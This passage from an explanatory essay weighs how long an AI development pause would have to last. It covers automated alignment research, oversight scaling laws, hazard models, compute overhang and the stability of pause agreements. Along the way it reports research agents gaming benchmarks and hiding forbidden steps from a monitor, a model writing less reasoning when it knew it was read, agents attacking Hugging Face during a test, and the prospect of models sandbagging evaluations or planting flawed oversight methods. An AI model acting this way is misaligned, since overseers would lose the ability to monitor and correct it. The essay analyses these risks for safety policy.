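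Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good benchmarks, and their title reflects this. A second version on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a bolder title and omits the word "largely" from the claim that the methods preserve general ability. The narrower title is the better guide to oversight research. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight as an example of the hard-to-supervise research that they did not attempt, because it has no benchmark that can settle whether a method worked. Five agents can try roughly 150 ways of making a model less sycophantic in two days, but nobody can yet score methods for checking answers that no person understands.

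*Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes the hope that agents could nonetheless do much of the experimental work on oversight, including research on how to detect AI systems that pretend to cooperate while pursuing other aims. The obstacles it lists include the difficulty of evaluating the agents' output and the possibility that the agents themselves are pretending. Such an agent could deliberately supply a flawed oversight method, and people who could not evaluate the method would then rely on it to check agents' work.

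Anthropic's study contains a mild version of this problem. The monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, read 1,601 records of the agents' work and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some had built training data to imitate the benchmark, and others had hidden a forbidden step. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it adds that future models may not.

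### Will methods built on paused models work on stronger ones?

Researchers in a pause would build and test their methods on the models available at the time, but the methods would also have to work on the stronger models that companies would train once it ended. Chen and colleagues tested a small step of this kind by taking methods that agents had developed on models with roughly two to seven billion weights and applying them to models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the improvement remained.

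In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to find alignment training for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The training it found closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, a tiny fraction of the usual amount. This is good evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one when the problems and tests are known. But Anthropic did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies now do a great deal of such training, and they would probably do more after a pause.

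Evidence on oversight itself is more discouraging. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, treated supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger AI that is trying to get something past it. Language models of different strengths played four games against each other, including debate and a game in which one model hides a flaw in a computer program and the other looks for it. Each model received an Elo rating, like those of chess players, for its general ability and another for how well it played each role. The role rating rose with general ability, but stayed flat where a model was too weak to play at all and where extra ability no longer helped.

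They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They considered a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about ten points for each point the weaker player scores. At this gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. The rates fell further when the supervised systems were stronger.

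These are simple games, and the figures for chains come from fitted curves, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own monitoring will fail. Still, they show that while the strongest system stays the same, researchers can narrow the gap by improving the overseer. After the pause, each more capable model widens the gap again unless the overseer improves too. How far a method developed during a pause can be trusted therefore depends heavily on the size of the first capability increase afterwards.

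A model can also change in ways that weaken an oversight method but have no fixed relation to the model's overall ability. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the model that wrote less when told of a reader, was harder to monitor. Even a monitor that was excellent at spotting bad intentions in earlier models' written reasoning could have had less to read in Astra's. The cause may be how OpenAI trained Astra rather than its greater capability. If so, a company could keep the method working by training its models differently, though it would give up some capability or time. But if written reasoning becomes less informative as models grow more capable, however they are trained, a longer pause spent on better monitors would protect the paused models and do little for their successors.

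Astra therefore partly supports Belrose's fear that researchers will hold on to ideas they cannot test. Most of the 2023 version of her argument no longer applies, because researchers now have models that cheat and deceive, and agents that can run hundreds of experiments on them. Her argument still applies to models that do not exist yet. During a pause, researchers could reduce the uncertainty about whether a method will work on those models by developing it using only a model from a year earlier, then trying it on the newest one without adjusting it. If it failed often across past generations, they would have little reason to trust it on the next. Somebody would still have to check the method on the first model trained after the pause, once the company had built that model and before it relied on the method.

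## How long would a pause have to last to pay off?

Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years both depend on how much each month of research lowers the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses an assumption about that to calculate how many months a pause would have to last. His model can show what a company would have to do during a pause to make it worthwhile, and how much the answer changes when an assumption changes. It can't show how dangerous AI is, because its inputs are other people's judgements.

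### Three uses for one stock of chips

When nobody restrains Gan's company, it devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Gan calls this full speed.

The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outdoes the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed it lasts 18 months. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and each better model speeds up the research on the next one. By the end, research runs 28 times as fast as at the start, and the company crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

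Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model. When a company devotes the usual 5% of its computing power to safety, a month of research removes 8.3% of that danger, so halving it takes about eight months. Adding computing power speeds this up less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A company that moved all its chips into safety research would multiply that share by twenty but learn only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.74, times as fast, so the danger would halve every 2.9 months.

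### Hazard, and its two sources

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the rate at which the catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. For example, a working refrigerator with about a 1% chance of breaking down in the coming month has a hazard of about 0.01 a month.

Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. For the refrigerator it comes to 0.12 over a year. The chance of a breakdown within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because a refrigerator that broke down in March can't do so again in June. The exact formula is

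probability = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Because a hazard is a rate, it can be greater than 1. At a constant hazard of 2 a month, the breakdown would come after half a month on average.

Gan splits the hazard in two, following a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given capability in operation, so it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from moving up to a stronger model, which may behave in ways that nobody has seen before, and its size depends on how much capability the company adds. A roofer on a ladder faces both kinds. His state hazard is that a gust of wind could blow him off at any moment, and it grows with his height and the time he spends there. His step hazard is that he could miss a rung,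 and it depends on how many rungs he climbs, however long he takes.

A roofer who stops halfway up can't miss a rung, but the wind can still blow him off. In the same way, a pause stops the step hazard while it lasts and leaves the state hazard running. Climbing more slowly only adds minutes in the wind, unless he uses some of them to put on a harness. Safety knowledge is the harness, and it reduces both dangers in the same proportion:

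hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge.

### When an extra month is worth having

An extra month of research lowers all the hazard still ahead, but it also means another month with the current model. Gan's test for a pause is therefore whether m × A is greater than w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Damon Binder used the same kind of comparison earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

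At the start of the takeoff period, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, because the first model is barely dangerous. With safety research at its usual share, m is 0.086, so a month's pause removes 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, of cumulative hazard. After month 15.9, a month's pause adds hazard instead, because the current model is dangerous by then and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

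This test does not depend on how long the pause lasts. If the company afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway, a pause that is worth starting lowers the risk whether it lasts one month or twelve, though each month removes less hazard than the one before. By Gan's formula, an early pause would break even if researchers were only about a fiftieth as productive as he assumes, but that result depends heavily on the first model being nearly harmless.

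Competition limits how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's companies stopped, the closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan therefore allows the company to reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, and works out how much safety it can achieve in that time.

### Seventeen months of research

Gan's regulator makes two promises. The company will meet the 12-month limit, and the hazard will never exceed a cap of 0.0492 a month. Spread over three leading companies, that is about 1.6% each. Lifland and colleagues had suggested 1% of existential risk per company per month as an example. The final model, before any safety knowledge, has a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. Keeping both promises takes the following:

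1. The final model is 2.82 ÷ 0.0492, or about 57, times too dangerous.
2. Reducing the danger by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With every chip in safety research, a halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
4. It has 30 months: the 18 of full-speed development plus the 12 of permitted delay.
5. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is about 0.57, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

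If it were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up one of the two promises. The 0.57 figure is also generous, because it is based on the company spending all 30 months on safety research alone, with no computing power left for building the final model.

### What the chips do during the pause

In the simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues propose, every chip serves customers, and Gan's company still learns at half the usual speed. Gan compares this with a pause in which customers keep their 45% of the chips and the half that had gone to capability research moves to safety research. In that pause, the company learns at 2.16 times the usual speed, more than four times as fast as in the first.

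With a year of delay in both cases, the customer pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%, and the safety pause lowers it to about 20%. A few percentage points of each reduction would remain even if researchers learned nothing, because chips accumulate during a pause and let the company pass through the dangerous levels faster afterward. Gan also tried nine other sets of assumptions about how safety research works, and the safety pause did much better in all of them.

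But the customer pause is much easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check that no chips are training or improving models. Enforcing the safety pause also requires someone to judge what counts as safety research, which is the difficulty Belrose raised. A government in a hurry would probably choose the customer pause because it is simpler to check, and most of the benefit in Gan's figures would be lost.

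A company could also do more safety research without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a rule that takes chips from customers, mostly early on, while capability research continues on schedule. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Slowing capability research as well, with the same loss to customers, would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. A pause should therefore be compared with a company that already devotes more compute to safety, and a pause that takes no more from customers than this adds very little. The much larger reductions in risk come from plans under which customers give up more.

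### Learning first, then catching up

In Gan's most effective plan, the company puts every chip into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original full-speed development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development takes one eighth of its chips instead of half. In the fullest version, the other seven eighths stay in safety research until the takeoff period ends at month 30, and no chips serve customers before then.

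This plan works only if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. The threshold is higher than 0.57 because the replay brings back step hazard, which doubles the danger of the last stage in his example, so the company must halve the danger 6.8 times instead of 5.8. At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning provides 2.8 of those halvings and the 18 months of renewed development provide the other 4.0. Most of the protection therefore comes after the pause, and only if the company keeps nearly all its chips in safety research while it races through the most dangerous stretch.

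The risk of catastrophe under this plan is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is for research as productive as Gan assumes, and at the lower productivity the risk at full speed would be even higher. The company would lose 13% of the value of customer services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless of what the company earns. A real company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy enough chips to keep up that pace, and without them it could not follow the plan.

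A regulator who was sure that research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a version that reduces customer services less. The company would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21% of its chips to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of their services over five years, but still about half in the first two years. The table compares the plans at the productivity that Gan assumes.

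| What the company does | Development stops for | Safety share afterwards | Risk of catastrophe | Stays under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | No stop | 5% | 75% | No |
| Pause with all chips serving customers | 12 months | 5% | About 63% | No |
| Pause with research chips moved to safety | 12 months | 5% | About 20% | No |
| All chips to safety, then replay at the usual safety share | 12 months | 5% | 9% | No |
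| Cheapest replay that keeps both promises | 7.5 months | 40% | 8% | Yes |
| Fullest replay | 12 months | 87.5% | 2% | Yes |

How long the pause must last therefore depends on what the company does afterwards. If it kept serving customers during the pause and then returned to a 5% safety share, it would have to stop for 17.2 months to stay under the cap, five months more than the competition allows. (The match with the earlier 17.2 is a coincidence.) A company that kept 40% of its chips in safety research could resume after seven and a half months.

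The cap alone would still allow a 77% chance of catastrophe, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month adds up to 1.476 over 30 months. The risk in the last two rows is much lower because the hazard stays far below the cap until near the end.

These results also assume that what researchers learn on weak models fully protects strong ones, which the evidence on oversight gives reason to doubt. If half of the knowledge lost its value over the takeoff period, the fullest replay would need research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed. Belrose's argument that researchers learn more from stronger models matters less on its own. When Gan let safety research become three times as productive by the end, a pause at the very beginning was still best. Waiting was better only when he also assumed the loss of half the knowledge. The best time to pause was then about month nine, and the later date lowered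 the risk from 30% to 27%.

### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of permitted delay and the three companies. It also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government limited it. To estimate the productivity of research, Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in computing power. He then looked for the productivity that would give 40%.

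At 0.086 units of knowledge a month, a year of research cuts the later hazard to 36% of its original 1.386, or 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40%. So the 8.3% a month used in all these results comes from two expert judgements and Gan's assumption about how they fit together. It would be circular to cite his model as evidence that a year's pause greatly lowers the risk, because he built that into the model. He may also attribute too much of the fall to 40% to research. Under the regime that the AI Futures Project has in mind, companies would have reasons to choose safer but less efficient algorithms, which could explain some of the fall.

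Nobody has measured safety productivity, as Gan acknowledges. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers don't supply the number, because we don't know how a model's higher score for honesty or resistance to jailbreaks affects the chance of losing control of a later model. If productivity is a quarter of the assumed level, a company that slowed down to obey a strict cap would fall 52 months behind and spend so long with dangerous models that the risk of catastrophe would rise by 20 percentage points. A 12-month pause that put the freed chips into safety research would still lower the risk by about 20 points. When safety research might be unproductive, a fixed-term pause looks safer than an open-ended slowdown.

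Many people would also start with a risk well below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. When he reran the model with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the required productivity stayed at 0.57 for any plan and 0.69 for the fullest replay. This is weak evidence that the results are robust, because he set the cap so that obeying it would use up exactly the year of delay, and he lowered it as the starting risk fell, to 0.0018 a month at 5%.

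A regulator could instead keep the original cap. Gan does not study that case, but his formula covers it. If every chip goes to safety research, the minimum time falls from 17.2 months to about 10.5 at a starting risk of 25%, 6 at 10%, and 3 at 5%. Taking chips from customers without a pause also helps less, lowering a 25% risk to 14%, a reduction of 11 points compared with 24 at the higher starting risk. People who disagree about the starting risk will therefore disagree about the length of a pause even if they accept the rest of the model.

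Gan's two working papers are from November 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check them. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He measures the harm of delay in deaths, rather than in lost services and a lost lead as Gan does, because people will keep dying of disease and old age while they wait for an AI that might cure both. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

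In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, waiting is often better.

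*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay before launch for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is 2.6 years if research removes half of the remaining risk each year and about 8 months if it removes a tenth. If research removes only a hundredth, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting has almost no benefit. Very fast progress also shortens the delay, because the risk is soon low. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow.

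These figures depend heavily on how people value their future. In the 8-month case, if people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If they are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, the best wait is about 1.1 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

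The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fairly describes Bostrom's results for low starting risks, but not his results for risks like those in Gan's main example. With Gan's figure for research productivity, a year of research removes about 64% of the hazard at the usual safety share and about 94% with every chip in safety research. The nearest rates in Bostrom's table, 50% and 90%, give waits of 4.6 and 1.9 years for a starting risk of 80%, both longer than the year that Gan allows. Bostrom's calculation does not include a rival who would catch up during the wait.

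The two disagree most about when the pause should come. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system, because they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then hardly any progress. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then waiting some months or a few years before full deployment. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach the productive phase sooner.

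Alexander's surgical pause rests on similar reasoning. Bostrom's version depends on the finished system being fairly safe to keep while people study it, and in his main model the danger comes at launch. Gan models a company that is in danger whenever a strong AI is running. If the company works at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a pause near the end comes too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time, which is some evidence that an AI can do harm before anyone launches it. Bostrom also models a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist, and there the best pause is shorter.

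Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly designed rules could fill the time with paperwork that crowds out real work on reducing risk, which in Gan's terms would mean very low safety productivity.

In the last version of his model, Bostrom replaces the fixed date with a series of safety tests. People test the system each time research has reduced the danger by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. They launch early, usually within a year or two, if the tests go well, and wait longer if the system keeps failing. Such tests can identify a clearly terrible system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one.

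## Would a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

Gan's most effective plan relies on the chips that a company accumulates while it holds development back. Many opponents of a pause see those chips as its main danger. Their argument, called the overhang objection, is that manufacturers would keep delivering chips during a pause and researchers would keep finding better ways to train models. When the pause ended, companies could use all of this at once, and capability would jump instead of rising in steps. Researchers would have tested their oversight methods only on the paused models, and the next model might be far more capable.

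Overhang has a hardware part and a software part. Compute overhang is the computing power that builds up while a rule bars large training runs and that companies could use for training as soon as the rule ended. Until then, companies can use the chips to serve customers. Algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that researchers find during the pause and that companies could apply as soon as it ended.

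### How large the jump could be

If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after a two-year pause it would have 16 times as much as at the start. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. With 16 times the computing power, a company could in principle repeat a five-month run in about nine days, or spend five months on a run 16 times as large.

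Better methods multiply that figure. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, two years of work would multiply the 16 by nine, giving 144. The threefold rate is an assumption for illustration. Outsiders can't measure the actual rate well because companies keep their best methods secret, and a pause might change it.

| Length of pause | Growth in computing power | Gain from better methods, if threefold a year | Combined |
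|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 243 times | About 249,000 times |

Without a pause, a company that trained a new model every six months would cover the factor of 144 in four steps, each a factor of about 3.5. Its staff could try their oversight methods on the first three models and repair what failed. If a two-year pause ended abruptly, they might go directly from their pre-pause model to the fourth.

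The stored chips could also run many copies of the new model. A reader of the research group AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, while a copy needs about eight to run. If that is right, the chips that trained it could run more than a thousand copies as soon as training finished, and 16 times as much computing power could run 20,000. A company could use those copies to develop the next model before anyone knew how to supervise the first.

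### Would companies catch up?

The table shows the worst case, in which a company recovers everything it missed. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if companies can get back to roughly where they would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it.

Stein-Perlman compares two simple pictures of whether companies can catch up after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve that a company rejoins when it resumes, so a two-year pause is followed by two years of progress almost at once. In the other, the company continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the reality is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where. One way to find out would be to ask how good a GPT-4-sized model trained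 in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, size is most of what matters and a company can catch up. If it would have been much worse, companies need the years of experience between one size and the next.

He gives several reasons to doubt full recovery. Engineers learn from each run how to do a larger one, so a company that skipped the middle sizes would probably waste some of its computing power. A paused company would also miss the revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data that stronger models bring in, and the faster research that AI tools allow. But a pause that let companies keep selling their existing models would preserve much of the revenue, and companies already have AI agents that can help with research, which they didn't have in 2023.

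Gan's model of the takeoff period gives a figure between the two extremes. Suppose a company pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its usual 50% share for capability research. By then it has four times the computing power. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research at first runs twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without a pause. Gan's formula then puts the end of the takeoff period at about month 23, compared with month 18 without a pause, so the company recovers nearly seven of the twelve months. It also gets through the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The pause therefore adds a year with weak models but removes more than three weeks from the period when people most need to test oversight.

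None of this happens if the limit stays in place or ends gradually. Stein-Perlman writes that a limit could end suddenly if it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after an alarming advance by a rival. Such a repeal worries him particularly for national rules, because foreign developers could keep going. He considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

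### Has this happened with other technologies?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts looked for precedents in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on cost and production, several hundred graphs in all. To count as overhang, a technology had to grow steadily, pause because of an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then grow rapidly back towards the old trend because something it depended on had kept improving. AI Impacts concluded that there were no examples.

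The closest case to a stored-up jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite return to the old trend before progress paused again. Very few people were spending money on record cars, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet sooner and more smoothly.

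The other cases fit less well. The capacity of optical fibre stalled and then caught up with its trend, but it stalled for a technical reason: the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. When the United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than before the ban, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in production costs. According to the post, advocates of nuclear power hope looser rules would make reactors about ten times cheaper, not a million times cheaper, as continuing the 1960s trend to today would imply.

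AI Impacts suggests reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom remove a restriction completely, because the coalition that won the restriction is still there when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it may be poorer. A ban also scares off investors and students, and people who have left for another field are slow to return. If the banned industry is the main buyer of an input, that input will improve more slowly. AI is one of the largest markets for advanced chips, so a pause would probably reduce spending on them.

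These are good reasons not to treat a jump as the default, but the search is weaker evidence than its one-word answer suggests. AI Impacts does not say how many technologies had an outside pause while their main input kept improving. If there were only a handful, finding almost no overhang is weak evidence of how often one follows such a pause. In the one case that came close to the right conditions, progress did speed up dramatically. One reader replied to AI Impacts that most technologies are held back by the need for research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mostly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. The argument about falling demand for chips also fails if companies keep buying them to serve customers. A pause in which every chip serves customers is the easiest to enforce, but it would also give companies the most reason to keep buying more chips.

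### What different bans leave running

A ban on large training runs would leave both kinds of overhang nearly intact. Companies would keep acquiring chips, and their researchers could test new methods in small experiments. Stein-Perlman doubts that such a ban would speed up work on methods, because the staff who plan bigger runs can't easily switch to that work and a company able to progress faster on methods would already be doing so. He adds that some improvements work only at large scale. If he is right, methods would probably improve at about the old rate or a little more slowly. But he wrote before AI agents could run hundreds of small experiments cheaply, so this estimate may now be too low.

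A ban on all capability research would leave a much smaller overhang. Under the rule that reserves every chip for outside customers, Lifland and colleagues expect some progress to continue in two ways. Companies might generate and store training data in advance, and people would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Researchers could also think up new training methods, but this part of the overhang should grow slowly because they would have no legal chips to test them on. Chips would still accumulate during the ban.

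Lifland and colleagues also propose an intermediate rule that reserves at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. They assume the safety research would produce capability gains worth another 5%, so the company effectively keeps 10%. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, going from 50% to 10% would slow research to about 45% of its previous speed.

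Gan's equations also cover a case he does not report, in which the computing power for capability research stays constant. The takeoff period would then last about 32 months instead of 18. Progress would continue because each better model speeds up work on the next. Meanwhile, the company's total computing power would grow to almost 40 times its original size. A freeze on research computing therefore slows progress without removing the overhang, and lifting the freeze after a year would let the company immediately multiply its research computing by at least four.

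Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown to add time late, when progress is most dangerous and AI systems can help most with safety. In their modelling, a fixed share for capability research adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research allows faster progress early and slows it more at high levels. Companies would keep buying chips, and the rule would constrain them mainly once their newest models became much better researchers than their old ones.

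### Can stored chips make a pause safer?

In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan isolates the effect of stored chips by assuming that safety research yields no knowledge. The company pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its usual research share. Waiting with a weak model adds only 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, while passing through the more dangerous levels faster afterwards removes 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

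So in this model the overhang helps. It reduces risk by roughly the same amount whenever the pause starts, but waiting adds more risk the more dangerous the AI system on hold is. The two effects are equal if the pause starts at month 12.8 of the 18, and starting later raises the risk.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that each step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when the company takes it faster. Supporters of the overhang objection reject this assumption, and Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if the danger rose more than in proportion to speed. These steps account for half of the original hazard of 1.386, or 0.693, and his figures imply that the whole saving would disappear if they became 25% more dangerous after the pause. The company moves between 35% and 100% faster at each level than it would have without the pause, and its staff have less time to test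 their oversight on each new model, so an increase of that size would not be surprising.

The effect of a pause also depends on how danger varies over the takeoff period. If every model in that period were equally dangerous to operate, the pause would raise the total danger, because the company would finish later and gain nothing by hurrying through the end.

### Why growing computing power shortens an agreement

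A pause between rivals can become less stable long before anyone lifts it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that both stop improving their models, one of them six months behind. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, rather than six, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and copying yields less as the gap closes. But its stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it would need 8.6 months if it began cheating after a year of compliance, and only 5.7 after two years. By then the visible gap between the countries would be unchanged, but the leader would have less than half as much time as at the start to discover the secret programme and restart its own.

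Inspections can make up for the shorter warning, but they cost money. In Gan's example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A country that cheats receives 3.2 if it gets away with it, and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the race resumes. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of catching it is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. When the follower needs 12 months, inspectors can reach that chance if they would find a secret programme within 31 months on average. If the follower needs less time, they must find it sooner.

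Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the price Gan assumes, that pays for inspectors who need 18 months on average to detect cheating, and they can deter it only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. From then on, deterring cheating would cost the countries more than the agreement is worth.

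| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

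In the example of a 36-month pause, the limit is month 31.8, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research makes the agreement safer and so worth more to both sides, which lets them pay for better inspections.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, without data, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. With the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in one of Gan's runs the follower overtakes the frozen leader and the leader still finishes first after restarting. Regardless of these choices, a secret programme needs less time to catch up with each month that computing power grows and the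 frontier stays frozen. Secret improvements in training methods, which Gan does not include, would shorten the warning further. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, so it would need much better inspections than those in Gan's example, or a way to stop the growth in computing power.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests addressing this problem with an agreement modelled on the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The AI agreement would aim for a minimum time between a country deciding to cheat and having a model above the agreed level. Since that time gets shorter as chips accumulate and methods improve, the countries would have to keep tightening their limits on computing power to hold it constant.

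### Designs meant to prevent a jump

The simplest remedy is to lift the limit slowly. Stein-Perlman recommends a gradually rising ceiling on training, or audits of training runs with safety tests, over a ceiling that expires. After the two-year pause in the earlier example, a ceiling that doubled every three months would take another two years to catch up with the available computing power, which would itself keep doubling every six. The ceiling would rise by a factor of two at a time instead of 16 at once, and evaluators would have three months to test oversight at each step. But a ceiling on computation does not limit improvements in training methods. If researchers had stored up a ninefold gain from better methods, the first run after the pause could use all of it even at the old size. A ceiling on measured capability would cover gains from both computation and methods, though companies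 might train their models to underperform on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this.

Limits on research computing are meant to avoid an abrupt end in another way, by slowing progress without stopping it. Auditors would measure how fast capability was rising and adjust the shares of computing power for customers and safety research accordingly. Companies would still have many more chips than they were allowed to use for research, so the limits would prevent a jump only while they lasted. Lifland and colleagues warn that unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project has therefore proposed an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction for international agreements, though it thinks domestic rules need this less.

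In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere went further and proposed a "hardwired pause", which would remove the chips that can train frontier models. Factories would make only inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training, and countries would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. In an op-ed in Mint, three of the researchers describe one type of inference-only chip that has an approved model's structure and weights built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them because companies replace their models so often. A pause would make them more attractive. The three think a pause like this could last a decade or more.

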